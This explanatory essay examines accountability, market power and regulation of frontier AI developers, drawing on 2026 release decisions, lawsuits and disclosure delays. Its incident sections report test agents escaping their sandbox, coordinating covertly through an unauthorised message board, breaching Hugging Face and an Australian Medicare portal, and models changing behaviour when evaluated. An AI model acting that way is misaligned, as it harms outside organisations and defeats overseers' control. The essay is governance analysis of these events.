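# How unclear accountability, market forces and weak regulation entrench power in AI

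## What accountability, market power and regulatory authority mean, and how they interact

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models that are among the most capable of their time and decide when, how and to whom to release them. Critics argue that their power is becoming hard to reverse, because outsiders cannot tell who answers for a decision, the market favours companies that are already ahead, and regulators lack the means to compel developers. Defenders reply that competition disciplines developers well enough, and that regulation often protects the firms lawmakers want to restrain. Much of the vocabulary for this dispute is older than AI and comes from scholars of public administration, economics and law who studied government agencies, railways, airlines and banks.

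### A release decision

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools, the model can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing every stage. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the work for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that it now believed they were sufficient. OpenAI had also defined the "Critical" threshold and run the evaluation itself.

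OpenAI's written rules are fairly clear about who inside the company could have stopped the release. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the same leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", in the framework's wording. The board of directors has more power, because it may reverse a decision and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, still refers readers to these decision rules.

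Authority outside the company is less clear. US officials reviewed Astra before its release, under a Trump administration scheme that can give them access to a model for up to 30 days. The scheme is voluntary. "But we of course did it," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). California and the EU require reports from OpenAI, but a reporting requirement does not by itself let an authority block a release. Whether an authority also has that power depends on the text of each law.

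A voluntary process can still have force. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Altman then told staff to expect a limited rollout but said this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the reviews "nominally voluntary", which seems about right. OpenAI also sometimes holds models back itself. Later in September it delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said in Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). This was real restraint, but it came from the same company that had approved the release a few weeks before.

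### Accountability needs a forum

Mark Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes two uses of the term, as a virtue and as a mechanism. As a virtue, accountability means being open, fair and responsible, but people disagree about which conduct deserves that praise. As a mechanism, it is an arrangement between two parties, and an observer can check whether it exists.

Most scholars start from a narrower definition of accountability, which Mark Bovens sets out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). In his account, one party, the actor, owes another, the forum, an explanation and a defence of what it has done. The forum may then question the actor and reach a verdict, which can have consequences for the actor. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. It must be a specific person or body, and the actor must feel obliged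 to come forward rather than free to offer whatever account it likes.

Some scholars would drop the last element and treat explanation and debate as enough. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes answering for one's conduct from handing over information. The sanction can be mild or indirect. An ombudsman often cannot punish anyone, but can expose mismanagement to a parliament that presses a minister, who then presses the agency. The forum also does not have to use its power. A regulator that has never fined a company may still hold it to account, provided the company believes a fine could come.

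By this test, publication alone is not accountability. Anyone can read OpenAI's account of Astra to learn what the company concluded, but readers cannot demand the underlying test results, rule that the safeguards were inadequate, or delay the launch. Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite for accountability because forums need information, but openness does not by itself lead any particular forum to scrutinize the company. He also distinguishes consultation from accountability. A company that asks the public for views before acting may still owe nobody an explanation afterwards.

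Medical devices are an example of the full arrangement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's conditions to six systems of AI oversight and rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strong on accountability. Manufacturers of AI-enabled devices must submit evidence before sale, and more than 1,250 such devices had passed through the process by early 2025. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of adverse events. Advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and if the answers are unsatisfactory, the FDA can issue recalls, require new labelling or withdraw permission to sell. Disclosure is useful here because somebody with power over the outcome reads it.

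### Why outsiders cannot see

Opacity, the condition of being hard to see into, has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the system itself is hard to understand. A modern AI model has billions of numerical parameters that no person wrote, and even a reviewer with complete access to them may not be able to predict what the model will do. Rost adds that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so test results may mislead even an overseer with full access. Requiring disclosure will not solve this problem, though better science might.

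Other systems are opaque because an operator prefers to keep them that way. COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a simple statistical model that predicts little better than untrained volunteers. A competent statistician could audit it with standard methods, but trade-secret protection prevents this. When a defendant's challenge reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the judges could not verify the method either. They allowed the tool with written warnings and barred courts from treating its score as decisive. A law forcing disclosure would remove most of the obstacle to auditing it.

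In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale examines deliberate secrecy in finance, search engines and credit scoring. He distinguishes plain concealment, such as a lock or a password, from legal secrecy, such as a confidentiality duty, and both from obfuscation, where a company answers a request for information with so many pages that nobody can find the relevant one. A company can therefore publish a great deal and still hide what matters. Pasquale's larger point is that companies and legislatures created this opacity and can undo it.

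Frontier AI is opaque partly for technical reasons and partly because companies choose to withhold information, and a company can easily present its secrecy as a technical limit. Nobody fully understands these models, but that does not justify withholding the minutes of a release decision. Rost suggests that trade secrecy dominates where the AI is weak and that technical opacity takes over as it grows stronger, but this is a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings of six cases. The most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions around them, so the ratings cannot show whether capability or weak institutions cause the harm.

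The rules of the US review scheme are also secret. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 called for the scheme within 60 days. According to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), officials went through the draft in August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the order classifies the tests of cyber capability and does not require officials to release the rest. Officials have a decent argument for hiding the tests, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass them. The argument is much weaker for hiding the procedure, which covers which models qualify, who sees the results and what happens when officials object. Because the terms are unpublished, a citizen could not check whether Astra had met them. The secrecy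 may also defeat the scheme's purpose. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described a worry within the industry that companies that were never briefed may decline to take part in something they know little about.

### Market power and regulatory authority

Market power is a seller's ability to profit from raising its price or lowering its quality because too few customers leave in response. A firm with 1,000 customers who each pay $10 a month for a service that costs $6 to supply earns $4,000 a month. If it raises the price to $11, it earns $5 per customer, so its profit rises as long as fewer than 200 customers leave. Far more than 200 may leave if they can easily switch to an equally good rival, but perhaps only 50 will if switching means rebuilding their company's software. Two firms of the same size could face these different situations, so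 size and even market share are only clues to market power.

In AI, "power" also includes control over what the public can use and with which safeguards, which prices do not capture. Power over prices and this kind of control often occur together, but a developer facing fierce price competition could still make a release decision that nobody outside the company can overrule.

Regulatory authority belongs to the state and has four parts. An agency needs a mandate, meaning a law that puts the conduct within its remit; information, which in practice means a right to demand documents or access; a sanction; and capacity, meaning enough staff, money and technical skill to use the other three. A shortage of any one can make the others ineffective. The FDA has all four for today's narrow medical AI, although Rost doubts that its methods will carry over to generative systems, whose outputs are harder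 to validate. The US review of frontier models gives officials information only as long as companies agree to supply it, and it has no published sanction.

### Capture runs in two directions

An agency with all four parts may still use them to serve the wrong people. Regulatory capture means steering rules or regulators towards the interests of the industry they govern. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

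Stigler began with what a state can offer a business: cash, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices. Cash is less valuable to an industry than it sounds, because every newcomer will claim a share. Barriers to entry keep the gains with existing firms. Restrictions on rival products can work equally well. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Voters put up with such policies because each loses a little and has little reason to study the matter, while the industry stands to gain a great deal and can pay for campaigns.

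Stigler overstated his case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" and that his data fit other explanations. Stigler found looser truck weight limits in states with longer rail hauls and inferred that trucks threatened railways less there. But sparsely populated states also have long hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads. Industries have also fought many environmental and consumer regulations and often lost, and a rule can benefit both an industry and the public.

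The important part of Stigler's argument for AI is that he mostly had strong rules in mind, ones that established firms could live with and newcomers could not, whereas people tend to picture capture as a rule that a lobbyist has weakened. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* records the criticism that the regulations OpenAI and Anthropic support might hold back smaller rivals. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) observes that even a worthwhile safety rule can weigh more on small firms. If light and heavy rules both count as proof that the industry won, an allegation of capture can never be disproved. To make a usable claim, anyone alleging capture has to name the firms that gain, the firms or people that lose, and the rule that a less pliable regulator would have written instead.

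### The suspected loop

Together, these pieces suggest how power could sustain itself. A leading developer uses its revenue to buy computing power, which improves its models, and to gain political influence through lobbying, campaign money and access to officials. That influence keeps the company's legal duties light, so it can keep test results, incident records and the reasons for its decisions private. Without that information, regulators struggle to draft precise rules, injured people struggle to prove their cases, and customers cannot compare the company's claims with a rival's. The company remains unchallenged and earns more, and the sequence starts again. This is entrenchment, in which an advantage helps to preserve itself and so becomes harder to reverse over time.

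Companies may also influence rules directly, without paying anyone, because they hold information that regulators lack. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites earlier legal scholarship arguing that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, and so turn to experts from the regulated industry for guidance.

Every step here is a hypothesis, and any of them could fail. The Trump administration began by removing safety-review requirements but within eighteen months was asking OpenAI to restrict a model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that influence reliably keeps duties light. Even evidence that every link is real would not show whether a lead will grow or shrink, because that depends on how strong the links are. Suppose a leader starts 10 points ahead of its nearest rival on some measure. If the loop carries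 forward 80 per cent of the previous year's lead each year, the lead falls to 3.3 points after five years, whereas at 110 per cent it grows to 16.1.

A simpler, rival explanation is that the leading companies are ahead because customers prefer their products, and that they will lose that position when someone builds a better one. On this view, large revenues are a reward for good work, and challengers can emerge only if legal duties are light. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents and suppress experimentation, and would instead rely on the general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which courts can adapt case by case.

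As long as the leader has the best product, outsiders can't tell whether merit or the loop explains its lead. The difference shows when its product falls behind. If merit explains the lead, customers should drift away and a rival with a better product should be able to get the computing power and permissions it needs. If the loop explains it, the leader should keep its position for some time despite its inferior product. Both can be true of one company, which may win a market fairly and then find ways to keep competitors out.

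Assessing any company, claim or rule therefore means asking whether there is an advantage, whether this mechanism caused or protected it, and whether it would be hard to reverse.

American trucking is an older case to which the same questions apply. Hauliers with a federal licence had an advantage because the law reserved interstate business as a common carrier for them. On the second question, Stigler had unusually good evidence. Freight traffic grew enormously while the number of licensed carriers steadily fell, and in the years just before he wrote, hauliers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates. Mergers could explain some of the fall, but not the volume of applications. The answer to the third question is mixed. The restrictions lasted about four decades, long enough to cover many hauliers' working lives, but deregulation removed them in the late 1970s and early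 1980s.

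## Finding out who can question, overrule or punish an AI developer

Accountability is easier to check for a single decision, because checking whether a company is accountable in general is nearly impossible. The questions to ask are who made the decision, who learned of it and when, who could have stopped it, and who can impose a consequence. An adequate answer gives names, offices and dates rather than phrases like "leadership", "our teams" or "in due course".

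The choice of which decision to examine matters. Launches are easy to study because companies write them up, but companies may never announce a decision to carry on or do nothing. Most of the important decisions in OpenAI's worst known security incident were of the second kind.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools and works through many steps by itself.) The tests measured hacking skill, so OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on public products. OpenAI's August technical report gives enough dates to reconstruct the decisions people made.

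| Decision (2026) | Who made it | Who knew, and when | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: work continues after staff see an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | The report names nobody | One internal team, at the time | OpenAI's managers, if the sighting had reached them |
| 27 June: a test run continues after a security alert | On-call response staff, who advised that it need not stop | The responders, that day | The on-call staff or their managers |
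| 7 July: hacking tests resume after repairs | The report names nobody | JFrog, which makes the faulty software, had heard about the flaw on 6 July | OpenAI's managers |
| 20–21 July: OpenAI discloses its agents' role | OpenAI, with regular reports going to its executives | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Hard to suppress, since Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own evidence |

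The restart of the tests on 7 July deserves the most attention. Ten days earlier, responders had worked out that the agents were leaving each other messages. On 5 July, after the software carrying those messages had crashed, a second investigation found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. Yet OpenAI says that the message board's existence was "not apparent" at that point to the leaders responsible for incident response, although two groups of employees had seen it, one of them in May. Within about a day of the restart, the agents were back on the internet, and by 11 July they were extracting data from Hugging Face.

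Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Without knowing who was responsible, it went to law enforcement and then published a notice on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

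OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also plans to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work, isolating systems and telling affected parties, which suggests that staff had not been sure who could call a halt. The delay is partly understandable, because a large research operation produces many alerts, most of them presumably harmless, and the one that mattered is obvious only afterwards. But that does not explain why the person or office that authorised the restart has not been named. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* listed two questions still open in September, among others: who authorised the restart, and where the report of the May sighting went.

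OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts and conversations with staff. They produced 91 pages. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period begins on the day of the restart, so it leaves out the May sighting and the advice of 27 June. An independent, thorough review can still miss the decision a reader cares about, so its terms of reference are worth reading before its findings.

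### From a letter to a lawsuit

Inside OpenAI, managers and the board can discipline staff or change the rules for all four decisions. Outside the company, several bodies with very different powers tried to act as what Bovens calls a forum.

Members of Congress first sent OpenAI letters, which can embarrass a company but do not compel it to answer. House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent 23 questions. OpenAI replied on 31 August, largely by pointing to material it had published or was publishing, and Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because it did not include the agents' logs. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. According to Axios, he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that its report had "redacted many important details".

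State attorneys general have more power to enforce their demands. On 3 August fifteen of them wrote to Altman in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, and warned that a court could penalise it for losing any if a case followed. They also demanded that it stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it had the tests under control. California went further and served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, which the California Department of Justice announced at the start of October in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state then sued on 16 November.

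California alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive. It wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial amount for a company of this size. Counting each person misled as a violation could make the total enormous. If the court counts by incident, the court order is the more serious threat, because it could cover decisions like the restart.

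OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. This reply has some merit, since the company that discloses the most gives prosecutors the most material. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Private parties can also sue, but they must first show that the matter harmed them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, says it qualifies because it spent its own staff time and resources on the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not joined it, and its chief executive said he saw no malicious intent. A victim that also does business with the developer may prefer cooperation to a court case, which is one reason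 to look for a forum that does not depend on the victim bringing a case.

### One harm, four firms

The table works best when one company makes the whole decision, but many AI products reach people through a chain of companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that most work on accountability has missed how these chains change the problem. Scholars have long worried about "many hands" inside an organisation, where so many people contribute that none of them gets the blame. In a supply chain, the contributors are separate firms, each of which keeps control of its own component and rents it to the next.

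A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with in turn, but past that it may not know who is involved or what they do with the data. Cobbe and her co-authors call this limit the firm's accountability horizon.

Suppose a mortgage lender buys a tool that summarises applicants' bank statements. A software firm built the tool on an AI developer's model, which the firm accesses through a cloud company. After the developer updates the model, the tool omits self-employed income from 1 summary in 100, up from 1 in 1,000. The lender then refuses a loan to a self-employed applicant, who loses the house to another buyer.

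The lender handles 300 applications a month, so it now gets about three bad summaries a month instead of about one every three months. It could easily put that down to chance. The software firm serves 50 such lenders and would notice 150 errors a month, but only if the lenders spotted and reported them. The cloud company sees that every request got a prompt reply. The developer knows that it changed the model but doesn't know that anyone uses it for mortgages. The applicant knows only the lender's name.

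Contracts then shift liability towards the firm that understands the model least. Cobbe and colleagues describe take-it-or-leave-it standard terms in which providers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service and disclaim responsibility for the results of its use. Such terms do not always determine who is responsible. In data protection cases, the EU's highest court has looked at who actually controls the processing, regardless of the contract, but it can do this only if someone brings a case.

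Responsibility can still be assigned when it is spread across several firms. Cobbe and her co-authors suggest separating the parts of a chain that determine the outcome from those a firm could replace without changing it. A different cloud company would have delivered the same faulty summary, so the cloud company matters least here. Most of the errors disappear with February's model. A check by the software firm after the update, or by a loan officer before the refusal, would also have caught many of them. The developer therefore has to answer for the update, and the software firm and the lender for not checking.

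Companies can also use their limited view of the supply chain as an excuse to avoid accountability. A developer could ask customers what they plan to use its system for, as banks must, but Cobbe and her co-authors expect these "know your customer" checks to let it see only a step or two further along the chain.

The 2026 incidents also involved more than one organisation. Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that one outside partner had built all four of the tests involved. But Anthropic chose to run its models in them without the usual safeguards,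 so naming the partner only partly answers who was responsible.

After two weeks of expert work, investigators in the Hugging Face case had still not identified everyone involved. OpenAI's agents had used an outside service as an intermediate step. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to say that an unknown third party had set up that service and labelled it with the name of a known security benchmark.

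### A founder whom shareholders cannot outvote

At some companies it is easy to see who is in charge but very hard to see who could overrule that person. Meta is the clearest case among the large AI developers. Its publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. According to its proxy statement for the 2025 annual meeting, Meta had about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 340 million Class B shares, and its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled nearly all the Class B shares. That gave him about 61 per cent of the votes with less than 14 per cent of the shares, so he would have won even if every other shareholder had voted against him.

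On the 2025 figures, Zuckerberg could also have sold roughly a third of his holding and stayed in control, provided the sold shares turned into ordinary one-vote shares. A founder who owns all the ten-vote shares, and no others, keeps a majority of the votes as long as those shares make up more than one-eleventh of the company's shares, or about 9.1 per cent.

Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. If the chief executive also controls the shareholder vote, the board can question him but can hardly remove him against his will. Directors still owe legal duties to the company and all its shareholders, who can go to court if they think the board has breached those duties. Regulators and prosecutors can also act without his support.

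Supporters of unequal voting rights say these let a founder invest for the long term without fearing impatient investors. The same protection would let a founder delay a profitable model because it was unsafe, which a chief executive under market pressure might not dare to do. This advantage depends on the founder's judgement, which shareholders cannot correct if it is wrong. Equal votes would not necessarily help the public either, since shareholders might vote for the faster release.

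### What a transparency score measures

Public rankings seem to offer a shortcut. The best known, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, covering what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), reported an average score of about 40, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

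The fall is probably partly real, but the averages aren't directly comparable because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies average 58 and three newcomers score 20 each, the average drops to 49 even though no company has become more secretive. It is safer to judge a trend by following one company's scores on the indicators that stayed the same.

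The scores also measure publication rather than accountability, so readers cannot learn from IBM's 95 who could stop the company from releasing a model. A company that told a regulator everything and the public very little would score badly. The index is most useful for finding out which questions a company declines to answer, because a forum would have to press the company on those.

### How long the affected people waited

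Disclosure delays are easier to compare if each record includes three dates: when the event happened, when the company discovered it, and when the company told the people affected. With only the total delay, readers can't tell whether the company took a long time to discover the event or to disclose it.

| Incident (2026) | Event | Company found it | Affected party told | Days to find | Days to tell |
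|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 | 0 |
| Medicare data portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 | At least 29 |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 |

The Medicare case began when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Australia's public health insurer. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed a warning on 10 September to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first looked at it the following afternoon.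 The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, so the government was responsible for some of the delay.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But a company can send a provisional warning and correct it later, as OpenAI did in July when it alerted Hugging Face on the day it saw the connection. Hugging Face had already gone public by then, whereas the Australian authorities did not know about the intrusion, which their systems had not detected, so OpenAI alone controlled the timing.

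Anthropic's case was less serious. Its Claude Haiku 4.5 model, told to perform example tasks on random web pages, filled in a Philadelphia police form, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. The submission went to spam and never reached homicide detectives. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the police calling the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The dates add up to 81 days, close to the 83 in the Medicare case. Anthropic was unaware of the problem for most of that time, so its case calls for better monitoring. It then took nine days to report the problem, whereas OpenAI took at least four weeks to report something it had already logged, which calls for a reporting deadline.

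Anthropic's hacking-test incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic began the review that found them on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all such tests the same day and made the incidents public a week later.

*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) notes that Meta and Google have also disclosed agents entering outside systems. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). These dates show only when the public heard. Judging whether either company was quicker than OpenAI or Anthropic would also require the dates of entry and discovery.

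The choice of discovery date can distort any such comparison. OpenAI took 55 days to contact Hugging Face if the count starts from the May sighting of agents on the internet, but less than one day if it starts from the July evidence. The comparison can also favor companies that never search their old records, because searching uncovers old incidents that are then reported with long delays. A long delay may therefore reflect a thorough search, so it helps to ask how many records the company examined.

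### Employees who could raise the alarm

Outsiders learn about an AI developer's quiet decisions mostly from the company or its employees. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

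The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, one of the two organisations that had studied the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

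Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can do legitimate safety work and still send a document that the rules protect, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who have annoyed it. Settling the matter would require evidence, beyond both sides' word, of what the researchers shared, what permission they had, and how OpenAI treated employees who made similar disclosures on other subjects. OpenAI holds most of that evidence, but a court could order it to produce the records.

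Whistleblower law may help less than its name suggests. California's SB 53, the frontier AI law signed in 2025, protects people who report risks, but its protection is fairly narrow (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's own requirements or created a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

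Whether SB 53 protects a whistleblower depends partly on who receives the report, and METR, a private organisation, is not one of the recipients the law lists. An employee who reported a concern to METR would therefore have a weaker claim under SB 53 than one who reported it to the attorney general, even if METR understood the concern far better. Other employment laws might still apply. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

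### Secrets that protect people

Companies have a good reason to withhold some of this information. The logs that Casar wanted record agents finding and using security flaws, and publishing the logs in full could give criminals working instructions and expose passwords. When OpenAI found the first flaw in JFrog's software, it told JFrog privately. This is normal practice because it gives the supplier time to fix the flaw before attackers hear about it.

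As with the US review scheme, the case for secrecy is much weaker for procedural details, such as the date of a decision, the office that took it, and the day a victim learned of it. Hugging Face published a reconstruction that included lines of code, and Forlini found OpenAI's report noticeably less technical. Hugging Face could better judge what was safe to release because the attack was on its own systems, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI could have given more detail without compromising security. An account can also identify the responsible office without printing a name or exposing a junior employee to abuse, for example by stating that "the head of security research approved the restart".

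Authorities can often see information that should not be public. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved US government bodies and notified each agency concerned. Such confidential disclosure supports accountability only if the recipient is a forum in Bovens's sense. Otherwise the recipient is just a better-informed audience, and the company may also be able to tell critics that the government already knows.

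According to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and some of the unpublished ones may have been trivial or unsafe to describe before repairs were made, but only someone with both lists can check.

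## Checking a company's claim to serve the public benefit

Most leading AI companies promise to work for humanity as a whole. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three of these promises. Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", OpenAI says its primary duty is to humanity, and Anthropic develops AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The wording is nearly the same, but the promises appear in very different documents. DeepMind's is on the "about" page of its website, and DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company. OpenAI's is in its charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state. Changing a certificate normally takes a shareholder vote, whereas a company can quickly rewrite a web page.

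A reader can test a company's claim to serve the public benefit by finding the document that creates the obligation, then checking who can enforce it, what information the enforcer gets, and whether anyone has ever enforced it. DeepMind's slogan fails at the first step because it creates no obligation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims take longer to assess.

### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe

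Both businesses are public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. A PBC is a for-profit company that can pay dividends and list its shares like any other, but section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

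Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have wide discretion in balancing competing interests. Suppose a board can release a model in June, or spend three more months on safeguards and lose $500 million in sales. The directors may choose either. A Delaware court would normally uphold their decision if they had informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and chose something a sensible person could approve. Ebrahim (2026) points out that the board also decides how to weigh the competing interests and what to report about them.

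Delaware's general rule, Section 366, requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The company need not show it to anyone else unless its founding documents require it. Ebrahim describes a stricter requirement, that a PBC must report every year to its shareholders and the public.

Under section 367, only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the company's shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

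The difference is enormous for a company of OpenAI's size. Its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, so a 2 per cent holding would be worth about $25 billion, more than very few investors have. Once OpenAI lists its shares, which it now plans to do in 2027, forty investors with $50,000 of shares each could together bring the same case. A listing may well increase the pressure for profit, but it would also make this part of the law usable. Investors might also use it to sue directors for sacrificing too much profit for the mission.

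The public cannot sue to enforce a company's stated public benefit. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely because they stand to gain from that benefit. Someone the company injures can still sue under other laws, such as negligence law, but they would have the same claim against a company with no stated public benefit.

### How OpenAI came under a charity's control

Unlike most PBCs, OpenAI is controlled by a charity. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that its founders had thought a public charity would serve the mission best. A charity has no shareholders, and a state attorney general polices how it uses its assets. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's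 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Donations could not pay for the computing power that large models need, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

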